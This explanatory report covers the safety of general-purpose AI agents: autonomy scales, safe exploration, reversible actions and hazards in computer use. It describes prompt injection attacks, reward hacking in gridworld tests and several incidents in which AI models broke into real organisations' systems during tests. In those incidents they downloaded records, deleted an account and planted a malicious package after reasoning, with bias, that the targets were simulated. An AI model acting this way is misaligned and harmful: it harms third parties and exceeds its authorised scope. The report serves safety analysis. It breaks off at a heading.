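# Safety implications of AI systems with general agency over computers, research and robots

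## What general agency means

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and observes the result. Most agents in 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and generates new text in response to its input. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as clicking in a web browser, running a command on a server, sending an order to a laboratory or moving a robot arm. General agency is the ability and permission to pursue many kinds of goals through many kinds of action. The actions considered here are operating computers, running research and directing robots. A system able and permitted to do all three could read the literature on a disease, order an experiment and send a robot to fetch the samples, with no person involved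 between those steps.

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have used it in different ways since the 1970s and that two leading developers still emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation in this field, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and imply nothing about consciousness.

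Agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Of 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 24 launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Companies advertise agents for gathering research, for office work such as sales and technical support, and for filling in forms and making bookings. Agents have gone furthest in programming. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Around that time, the evaluation group METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As of late 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Physical work lags behind. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper updated July 2026)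 places robots and autonomous vehicles largely in research and early deployment. Language models have begun to help people operate robots, however, and Anthropic's Project Fetch tested this with a robot dog.

### The cycle, step by step

Chai and Railton use the example of buying a cinema ticket. A slightly fuller version shows how the cycle works. A user asks an agent for a ticket for Friday evening. The request is added to the model's context, the text the model processes at each step, along with a list of available tools and notes from earlier conversations, including one that the user dislikes late showings. The model first outputs a structured request to search Friday's listings. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the listings to the context. On the next pass the model requests reviews of two films, and on the following pass it selects a 6.30 showing and fills in the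 booking form. The cinema's site returns a message that the showing has sold out. The software adds this message to the context like any other observation, and the model then requests the 7.15 showing. When a confirmation number comes back, the model writes a message to the user and the cycle stops.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into perception (here, reading the listings), reasoning (picking the showing), memory (the note about late films) and action (the booking). The process produces a chain of states, actions and observations, which *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the basic unit from which agents learn. To evaluate the agent, developers have to check whether a valid ticket exists at the end, whereas they can evaluate a chatbot by grading its answer.

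Each of the model's requests reaches the cinema's site through software, where safeguards can refuse it, log it or hold it for a person's approval. But the cycle also lets the model act on its mistaken beliefs. If a chatbot confuses two dates, it prints the wrong one and the reader may notice, whereas an agent buys a ticket for the wrong night and then books a restaurant for that night too.

### Capability, authority, access and autonomy

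Capability is what a system can do if nothing prevents it. Authority is what people have permitted it to do. The scope of a permission is the systems, materials, places and purposes it covers. Access is what the system can technically reach, which may be more than its authority covers. Autonomy is how much the system does between human decisions.

The ticket-buying agent may have the capability to operate almost any website. It has the authority to make one purchase, and the scope of that authority is one cinema, one payment card and one evening. If the user is also logged in to a bank and an email account in the agent's browser, the agent has access to both. Its autonomy depends on whether the user confirms the payment.

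Security specialists use the principle of least privilege to try to close the gap between what a system can access and what it is authorised to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adapts the principle to agents. In its version, an agent should have only the access its current task needs, the limits should change with the task, and any further access should require explicit authorisation.

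An agent's autonomy does not determine its reach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. It is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. A second agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has far more reach and less autonomy.

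A weak model with wide access can be more dangerous than a strong model with none. AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human players of the board game Go, could affect only the game. By contrast, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes how an agent running a power grid, unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, might overload the line, burn it out and cause a power cut. An agent that controls the grid could do this without being highly capable.

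Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to score 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The scores are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated, so the order of the scores is more reliable than their exact values.

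The contrast between AlphaGo and the grid holds only while the strong system stays confined. One hazard in the Singapore document is an agent that escalates its own privileges through its tools or other agents. A capable enough model can use its abilities to gain access it wasn't given, which makes it harder to confine.

### Dimensions and levels

A single label hides most of these differences, so *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Its profiles of four systems, some now several years old, show how the grades differ.

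| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy ranges from that of a system that can act only as its principal dictates to that of one that performs every task without oversight. A system's grade of autonomy does not describe what the system can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the highest grade undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are tightly limited and its alignment is robust.

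Efficacy is meant to supply that by combining how much a system can change its environment, from observation only up to near-complete control, with how consequential the environment is. Environments may be simulated, mediated (every effect passes through a person) or physical. Systems that can only observe score 0 in every environment. For other systems, each step up in either respect adds one grade, so a machine with limited influence over physical objects scores 3, and so does a program with complete control of a simulation. That equivalence is hard to accept, since an operator can reset a simulation but cannot undo a collision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a heuristic and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility. The grid also has no separate column for computer operation, the most commercially mature kind of agency. An agent that deletes a company's database, for example,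 acts neither through a person nor on a physical object.

The simplest goals are single goals that a system pursues directly. More complex goals are ones it must break into subgoals, and the most complex are ones it generates for itself. One rough measure of complexity is how long a person would need to do the same task. Complexity is a poor guide to harm, because a single step, such as opening the wrong valve, can cause serious harm.

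Generality is the number of domains of human cognitive work in which a system performs well. A language model that gains control of a robot arm keeps the same generality grade, even though it can now act in a new way. General agency, as used here, therefore requires both high generality and efficacy in several kinds of environment, and no single grade measures both. The grades also omit learning, which Lassiter and Bent include among their five dimensions. Chai and Railton argue that every action is also an experiment, because its outcome may contradict what the agent expected. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed building agents that learn mainly from the outcomes of their own actions.

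For autonomy alone, finer scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and itself adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues. These levels describe the user's role. Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the computer fixed, give the agent one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only what the user does:

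- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises on demand.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps some of the tasks, and either can work on its own part. The user can take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for preferences. The user can comment or pause the work but cannot take the controls.
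- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or an action that requires approval.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent delivers the whole report. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to their 30 products. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5, but one product could span most of the range, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at 3 to 5. The level therefore depends more on how a product is used than on the product itself. It also doesn't translate directly into risk. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to produce the same result.

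The way people use agents also drifts from how the agents were designed to be used. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised the agent but had not stopped supervising it.

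### Hard cases

A factory robot that repeats one welding motion acts with great force but hardly counts as an agent, because it selects nothing. Chai and Railton place a motion-sensitive light switch near the bottom of their range of agency. They count a robotic vacuum cleaner as a low-order agent because it learns a map of the room and starts when it detects dust. A welding arm that ignores what is in front of it ranks below the vacuum cleaner. The arm can still kill a person who steps into its path, but because it lacks agency, engineers know its motion in advance and a fence is enough protection.

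A chatbot whose advice a person follows is the opposite case, because it can reason extensively but cannot act on its own. Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. Their index includes only systems that can change things on a computer and choose their own tools, so this chatbot would not qualify as an agent. The distinction weakens if the person carries out each instruction without judging it and types back the result, because the chatbot can then act and respond to what happens, using the person as its tool. Whether it counts as an agent should depend on whether anyone makes a real decision between its output and the effect.

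A language model without a body can still be an agent doing research if it orders experiments from a cloud laboratory and uses the results to choose the next ones. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by specifying experiments in software. The model uses the order form as a tool, just as it would use a cinema's booking page. OpenAI's GPT-5 worked this way with the automated laboratory of the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model's access extends to whatever experiments the laboratory will run, and staff who review its orders reduce its autonomy without changing its capability.

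In the last case, one planner directs a team of specialised programs, one each for web searches, chemistry and controlling a robot. Each program is narrow, but the team may still have general agency, and Chai and Railton accept that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. Autonomy is harder to assign. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system, so the chemistry program could sit at level 1 because the planner directs its every step, even though no human decides anything. A safety assessment therefore has to count the steps taken between human decisions, and treat the team as one system wherever one planner sets the tasks and passes on the permissions.

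### Three routes to harm

Such systems can cause harm by accident, through misuse, or through misaligned behaviour. Suppose that toxic gas fills an automated laboratory. This would be an accident if a supplier had mislabelled a bottle and the system mixed two reagents that it had no reason to keep apart. It would be misuse if a customer had ordered the reaction to obtain the gas. It would be misaligned behaviour if the system had been told to raise the yield and switched off a ventilation check that slowed the work. Behaviour is misaligned when the system pursues something that developers or users did not want, or pursues what they wanted by means they would reject.

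The division follows Shah and colleagues, who distinguish mistakes, misuse and misalignment, and add structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault. Their definition of misalignment requires that the system knowingly cause harm, though they use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers even biases learned in training. The wider definition above avoids having to establish what a system knew, but misalignment can still be hard to distinguish from an accident. An investigator who finds the ventilation check switched off may be unable to tell whether the model misunderstood the check's purpose or bypassed it because it was in the way.

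The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups reliability failures and loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside malicious use and systemic risks. Separating accidents, misuse and misalignment is useful because they have different remedies. Testing and staged deployment reduce accidents, while vetting users and restricting dangerous capabilities reduce misuse. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing misalignment through better oversight during training, backed by controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

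They also expect mistakes to be significantly less likely than the other two to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering has made such harm from human error extremely rare. General agency gives some reason to doubt this, since engineers test for foreseeable tasks and a general system keeps receiving new ones. The routes can also combine. In one of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

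## Learning by trial and what exploration costs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. It learns nothing directly about actions it never tries, so it must sometimes take an action whose result it cannot predict. Taking an action partly to learn what it does is called exploration.

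Suppose such a system controls the temperature of a chemical reaction and its reward is the yield. It has recorded yields of 60% at 50°C and 70% at 60°C. If it always repeats the best setting so far, it will stay at 60°C, even if 75°C would yield 90%. It can find out only by running the reaction at 75°C, where the mixture might also boil over. Textbooks and computer models narrow the range of likely results, but some uncertainty remains.

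In a simulator, a bad guess results in a low score and wastes some computing time, and the engineer can start again. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and its lost games harmed nobody. Outside a simulator, a bad guess can do damage that can't be undone, such as bursting a reaction vessel.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

One natural rule is to let a system explore freely where people can reverse its actions, and to require permission elsewhere. But it is hard to know beforehand which actions are reversible. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) includes a prompt that tells language-model agents to execute actions rather than assume their effects, and to keep track of which actions are irreversible. An agent that follows this advice may learn that a deletion is permanent by deleting something. This is harmless in a practice environment that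 researchers can restore, but it could be disastrous on a company's live database.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) instead classify actions in advance by how reversible they are. They count an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their scale runs from R0, for actions that only read data, to R4, for disclosure to outsiders and any action the software does not recognise. They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call, putting 333 in R0 and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in R4. These ratings are far from settled. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, 75 matched the draft and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

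Their tests also show that undoing a change can erase someone else's data. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a second writer had added in the meantime. Deleting a newly created database table can leave the database looking as it did before while destroying a row that another user had entered. The classes also did not reduce interruptions for users. In a replay of 1,209 harmless runs, software using them would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a cruder rule that asks before every change.

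Physical work is even harder to reverse, because a laboratory cannot restore a used-up sample from a backup. Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them. A robot arm can return to its starting position, but it may already have hit someone.

### The proposal to learn from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint of a book chapter, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should do much more of their learning by acting in the world. They argue that language models have learned mainly by imitating people, that the most useful human data is running out, and that imitation cannot produce new discoveries. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

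The agents they envisage would learn continuously over months or years, carrying what they learn from one task to the next. These agents would act through ordinary computer interfaces, code and scientific instruments, for example by operating a telescope remotely or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. They would plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of their actions.

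The largest change concerns rewards. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of an answer or a proposed experiment, made before anyone has seen the consequences. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because an agent gets no credit for a good idea that its reviewers fail to appreciate. They would instead base rewards on results measured in the world, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or tensile strength for an agent looking for new materials. To keep people in charge, they suggest a neural network that selects and combines such measurements according to the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user reports being dissatisfied.

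### The safety claims

Silver and Sutton give safety arguments on both sides. They accept that, by default, people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. Operators can add approval points, though this slows the agent down, so the number of opportunities is partly a design choice. Their description also suggests a deeper problem, because an agent with a goal a year away may take steps that are detrimental in the short term, and a supervisor who sees only one step will find it hard to tell a useful sacrifice from a mistake.

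They also accept that systems that think less like humans may be harder to interpret. AlphaProof found its proofs very differently from human mathematicians, but this did little harm because software checked every proof. No equivalent software can verify that a new chemical experiment is safe before someone runs it.

Proponents of learning from experience argue that it lets an agent adapt. The agent could work around broken hardware, or notice that its behaviour is distressing people and change it. Both abilities are useful, but each can also be dangerous. A system rewarded for yield has much the same reason to work around a ventilation check that keeps stopping the reaction as it does a faulty part, and the same skill will get around both. An agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress can earn that reward by hiding the cause from the people affected.

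Silver and Sutton also argue that people can correct a badly chosen reward as they go. In their example, people could change the reward of a paperclip-making agent at the first signs of concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. This argument is persuasive for harm that builds up slowly and visibly, as long as people still control the reward. But changing the reward later would not prevent an irreversible accident on the first attempt. Silver and Sutton concede that trial and error does not guarantee perfect alignment.

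Their last argument is that physical experiments, such as trials of a drug that AI helped design, take time, and that this may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. The limit applies only where progress depends on physical results. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs needed no laboratory, and neither does most software research. And even where experiments are physical, a company can run many in parallel. But slow trials also delay evidence that a system is safe.

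### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing this programme. The London company dates from November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). In April it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, announced that it would invest alongside the state-owned British Business Bank and help the company get access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. A computing agreement with Google Cloud followed in June (Google Cloud, 2026). In September the company confirmed that it had hired six senior people as "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind. One of the four, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover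 new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, describes a more radical plan than the 2025 chapter does. The system would learn without human data, "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, the system could explore it safely and at little expense, but slow physical trials would no longer limit how fast it learns. None of these announcements describes a trained system or explains how the company would limit what such a system may try outside its training world.

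Sutton has cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system must keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, a system that learned in a simulator would have to keep exploring in the real world.

### Limiting expected harm

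Researchers usually express safe exploration as a problem with two separate scores, reward and cost. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The aim is to find the policy that will

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E is the expected value (the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability), cost measures harm, and d is the amount of expected harm that people will tolerate in one run. Safe exploration requires the system to respect the limit in every training run, including the first.

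*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) explains that keeping the scores for reward and harm separate stops a system from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. If designers instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm.

The limit's weakness is that it applies to an average. An experiment with a 1-in-100 chance of causing 1 unit of harm has an expected harm of 0.01 (0.01 × 1). An experiment with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing 10,000 units has the same expected harm (0.000001 × 10,000). With d set at 0.01, the system may run either one. Over a million runs, each would cause about 10,000 units of harm on average. The first would do so through about 10,000 minor accidents, and the operators would notice the early ones and change the procedure. The second would probably give no warning before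 a single disaster.

Designers could give foreseen disasters far more weight in the calculation, but a harm that nobody thought to include would have none. Some versions, including that of Wendl and colleagues, also discount later harms. At 1% per step, for example, a harm 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of the same harm now.

Designers could instead limit the probability of harm. A single limit makes matters worse here, because a rule that no experiment may have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing any harm would forbid the frequent small accident and permit the rare disaster. Designers need a separate limit for each level of severity. For example, limits of 1 in 50 for harm of size 1 or more and 1 in a billion for harm of size 10,000 or more would permit the small accident but forbid the disaster.

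Even tiny probabilities add up, however. If a laboratory runs an experiment with a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster a million times, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Someone also has to establish that the probability is that low.

### Trying only what the model predicts to be safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation, which Sui and colleagues developed in 2015, restricts a system to settings it predicts are safe. Engineers start with at least one setting they know is safe. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, estimates the danger at every untested setting, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the tested ones. The system may try a setting only if the pessimistic end of the estimate is within the safety limit. Each new measurement narrows the margins around it, so the permitted region grows.

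In the earlier reaction, suppose the vessel can withstand 5 bar and the pressure at 60°C is 2 bar. The engineers assume that pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar per degree. The pressure therefore cannot exceed 4 bar at 80°C or 5 bar at 90°C, so the system may heat the reaction to 90°C but no higher. It tries 80°C and measures 2.5 bar, which raises the limit to 105°C. If the reaction runs away at 95°C and the pressure jumps, the engineers' assumption was false, and the system could burst the vessel while staying within its temperature limit.

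The guarantee therefore needs several things to be true:

- The engineers know at least one safe starting point.
- They know a limit on how sharply the danger can change between neighbouring settings.
- Random errors in the measurements follow the assumed pattern.
- The measurements capture the danger that matters, and the process does not change over time.

Even then, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Some such assumptions are unavoidable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the system it will control. The method has worked on real equipment, but Wendl and colleagues point out that it can handle only a few parameters and typically doesn't account for how one action changes the situation for the next.

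### Results on real robots

Wendl and colleagues designed an algorithm, SOOPER, for sequences of actions. It starts with a cautious backup policy that engineers obtain from a simulator or old data. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then switching to the backup. If the total is below the limit d, the system takes the action; otherwise the backup takes control. They tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the backup policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

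This is an advance because the car learned on the track and not just in simulation. The mathematical guarantee is only that the *expected* cost stays below d with high probability, so the rare disaster of the earlier example could still happen. Limiting the probability of reaching particular dangerous states remains future work, as does learning without resets between runs.

Vignola and colleagues instead use an algorithm that draws many plausible models of how the car might respond and accepts a policy only if it stays within the limit in all of them. Their theorem gives the number of models needed for a guarantee, which can be very large. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover a system that uses fewer, so confidence in that system rests on experience.

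*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on fixed geometric rules to keep a robot safe while it learns, and replays parts of a successful demonstration when the robot gets stuck. Geometric rules are easy to inspect, but they can exclude only dangers that a designer can describe using shapes and positions.

### What a clean record shows

When no theorem applies, operators often point to a record without accidents. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of an accident and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

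(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

For 29,527 clean trials, a number from the laboratory work described later, the bound is 3/29,527, or about 1 in 9,800. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone cannot rule out a rate that would produce roughly 100 accidents in a million trials. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, a laboratory would need three million clean trials, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. A bound of 1 in a billion would take 1,000 times as long.

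The calculation also gives too low a bound for many real records. If the 29,527 trials came from 100 batches, and everything in a batch shared the same reagents and settings, the record might provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The bound would then be about 3 in 100. Undetected accidents also count as clean trials.

Exploration undermines the bound more seriously, because 3/n applies only to further trials of the same kind. Suppose the next million trials include 10,000 of a kind that the laboratory has never run. The old record gives a statistical bound on the accident rate for the other 990,000, but not for these. Systems that explore run new kinds of trials routinely. SOOPER, for example, adds a bonus for actions whose results its model is unsure of, which steers it toward situations that its record covers poorly. Extending the old bound to new experiments requires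 a reason from chemistry, physics or engineering to think that they resemble the old ones. If that reason is wrong, the bound may not hold.

### Exploration by language-model agents

The guarantees for robots depend on a mathematical model of how the surroundings respond, and nobody has such a model for the internet or the people who use it. Research on language-model agents has therefore relied more on experiments, which have repeatedly found that these agents explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that they systematically commit to an approach too early in interactive tasks. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) says a similar problem arises in training because reinforcement learning mostly refines what the model already tends to do. Its remedy is to have the model write down varied strategies before it acts, which allowed agents to learn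 tasks that the original model could not solve.

An agent that explores little can fail to discover the safe way to do its task, even though less exploration might seem safer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this in gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. The agent sees one score, while a hidden score records whether it behaved safely. Reinforcement learning did not correct unsafe behaviour. The models, which had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, soon settled on a strategy that earned reward, before they had come across the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, some models with good safety scores turned out to have misunderstood the puzzle, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting clean safety records.

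In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), agents worked out their own safety rules from a simple yes-or-no signal of danger. In a puzzle where a supervisor is sometimes absent, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on Gemini 3 Flash Preview both reached a hidden score of 41 with this method, compared with 17 for agents that did not learn from experience. In a boat-racing puzzle, agents that reflected only on their reward began with safe behaviour but learned to exploit the scoring.

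This supports Silver and Sutton's hope that agents can learn from signs of human concern, provided the signal reaches the agent early enough. An agent in a gridworld can run into danger, receive the warning and try again, but one in a laboratory may get no warning before an accident.

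## Acting through computers

An agent can operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. At each step the model receives a screenshot and returns a position to click or text to type. Many agents don't use the screen and instead write commands for the operating system, or send requests directly to a service such as an email provider or a payment company. Commands are quicker than clicks, and a single command can delete ten thousand files.

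Online services usually check only a credential, such as a password, a card number or an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software), and accept anyone who presents it. Credentials are text, which a language model can read and copy, so an agent with access to one service can gain access to others. Suppose a small firm lets an agent manage its email. The firm's accounting service and web host send password-reset links to that inbox, so the agent can get into both. An old message contains the details of the company card, which the agent could use to rent more computers. The office network may include machines that accept any request from inside it. The owner authorised the agent to manage email, but its access now covers most of the business.

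### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An outsider can exploit this access without stealing a credential by hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. This is called prompt injection. The model receives the material and its user's request as one stretch of text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user. If an email contains an instruction to send the firm's invoices to a new address, the agent may follow it, using the authority the firm gave it.

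Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, tested four widely used agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They put software between each agent and its tools so that a simulated attacker could alter what the tools returned. A separate program then checked the agent's actions and the state of its files and accounts for actual harm. They published 1,600 test cases covering 124 kinds of risk. When the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results, the average attack success rate was as high as 93.9%. That is higher than we should expect from prompt injection alone, because this attacker could also speak as the user and adapt to each reply, which gives much more control than planting text on a web page.

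In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents broke into other people's systems while working on tasks that their own developers or testers had set. No attacker was involved, unlike in prompt injection, where the agent serves one.

### Real, in scope, acceptable to the owner

Before acting on a computer system, an agent can misjudge whether the system is real, whether it is in scope, and whether its owner would object. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the others. In a training exercise with several teams, another team's practice machine is simulated but still out of scope. When a bank hires a security firm to attack its website, the website is real and in scope. However, the bank's permission does not bind the company that hosts the website, which would object if the testers read its other customers' data.

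An AI that mistakes a real system for a simulation tends to miss the other two issues as well, since a simulated company has no owner to upset. Anthropic found an example in the training of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models in mid-2026. The model had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's. It noted that this might be financial misuse, but that it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment) anyway. The website was simulated, but the same reasoning would lead the model to make the same purchase on a real site it had mistaken for a simulated one.

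### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. They switch off the filters that block hacking in released products so they can see what the model can do.

In July 2026, prompted by an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of such cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed on 30 July that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All the exercises came from one outside company, Irregular. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. The instructions also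 set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found no other incidents as severe. Claude may be unreliable at detecting its own misconduct, but the search did find all four incidents already known.

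The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways forward, and eventually gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Its reasoning treated the machine as part of the exercise and never addressed whether the model had permission to access it.

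In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It wrote in its reasoning that the site and its users were real, but it continued the attack. It downloaded user records, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account.

The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

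Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but in the same passage it concluded that this PyPI was probably simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One system exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

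Mythos 5 and the research model were therefore wrong about what was real. Opus 4.7 was right about that and wrong about scope.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It argued that the models were working from false information and that it was arguably reasonable for them to think what they found was a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

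By the end of August Anthropic had also named two faults in the models themselves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) called them motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The fuller assessment of 9 September calls them biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing to try to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong to base on what Claude said it believed.

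If a model's reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it continue, its statement that nothing is real may result from that bias, so the statement cannot show that the model acted in good faith.

Nearly all the evidence on these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and sells them. In September the company signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR's earlier work for Anthropic was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the company's report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though they say the process changed none of their conclusions.

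### Re-running the transcripts with edited evidence

To find out what drove the models, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts after changing what they had seen.

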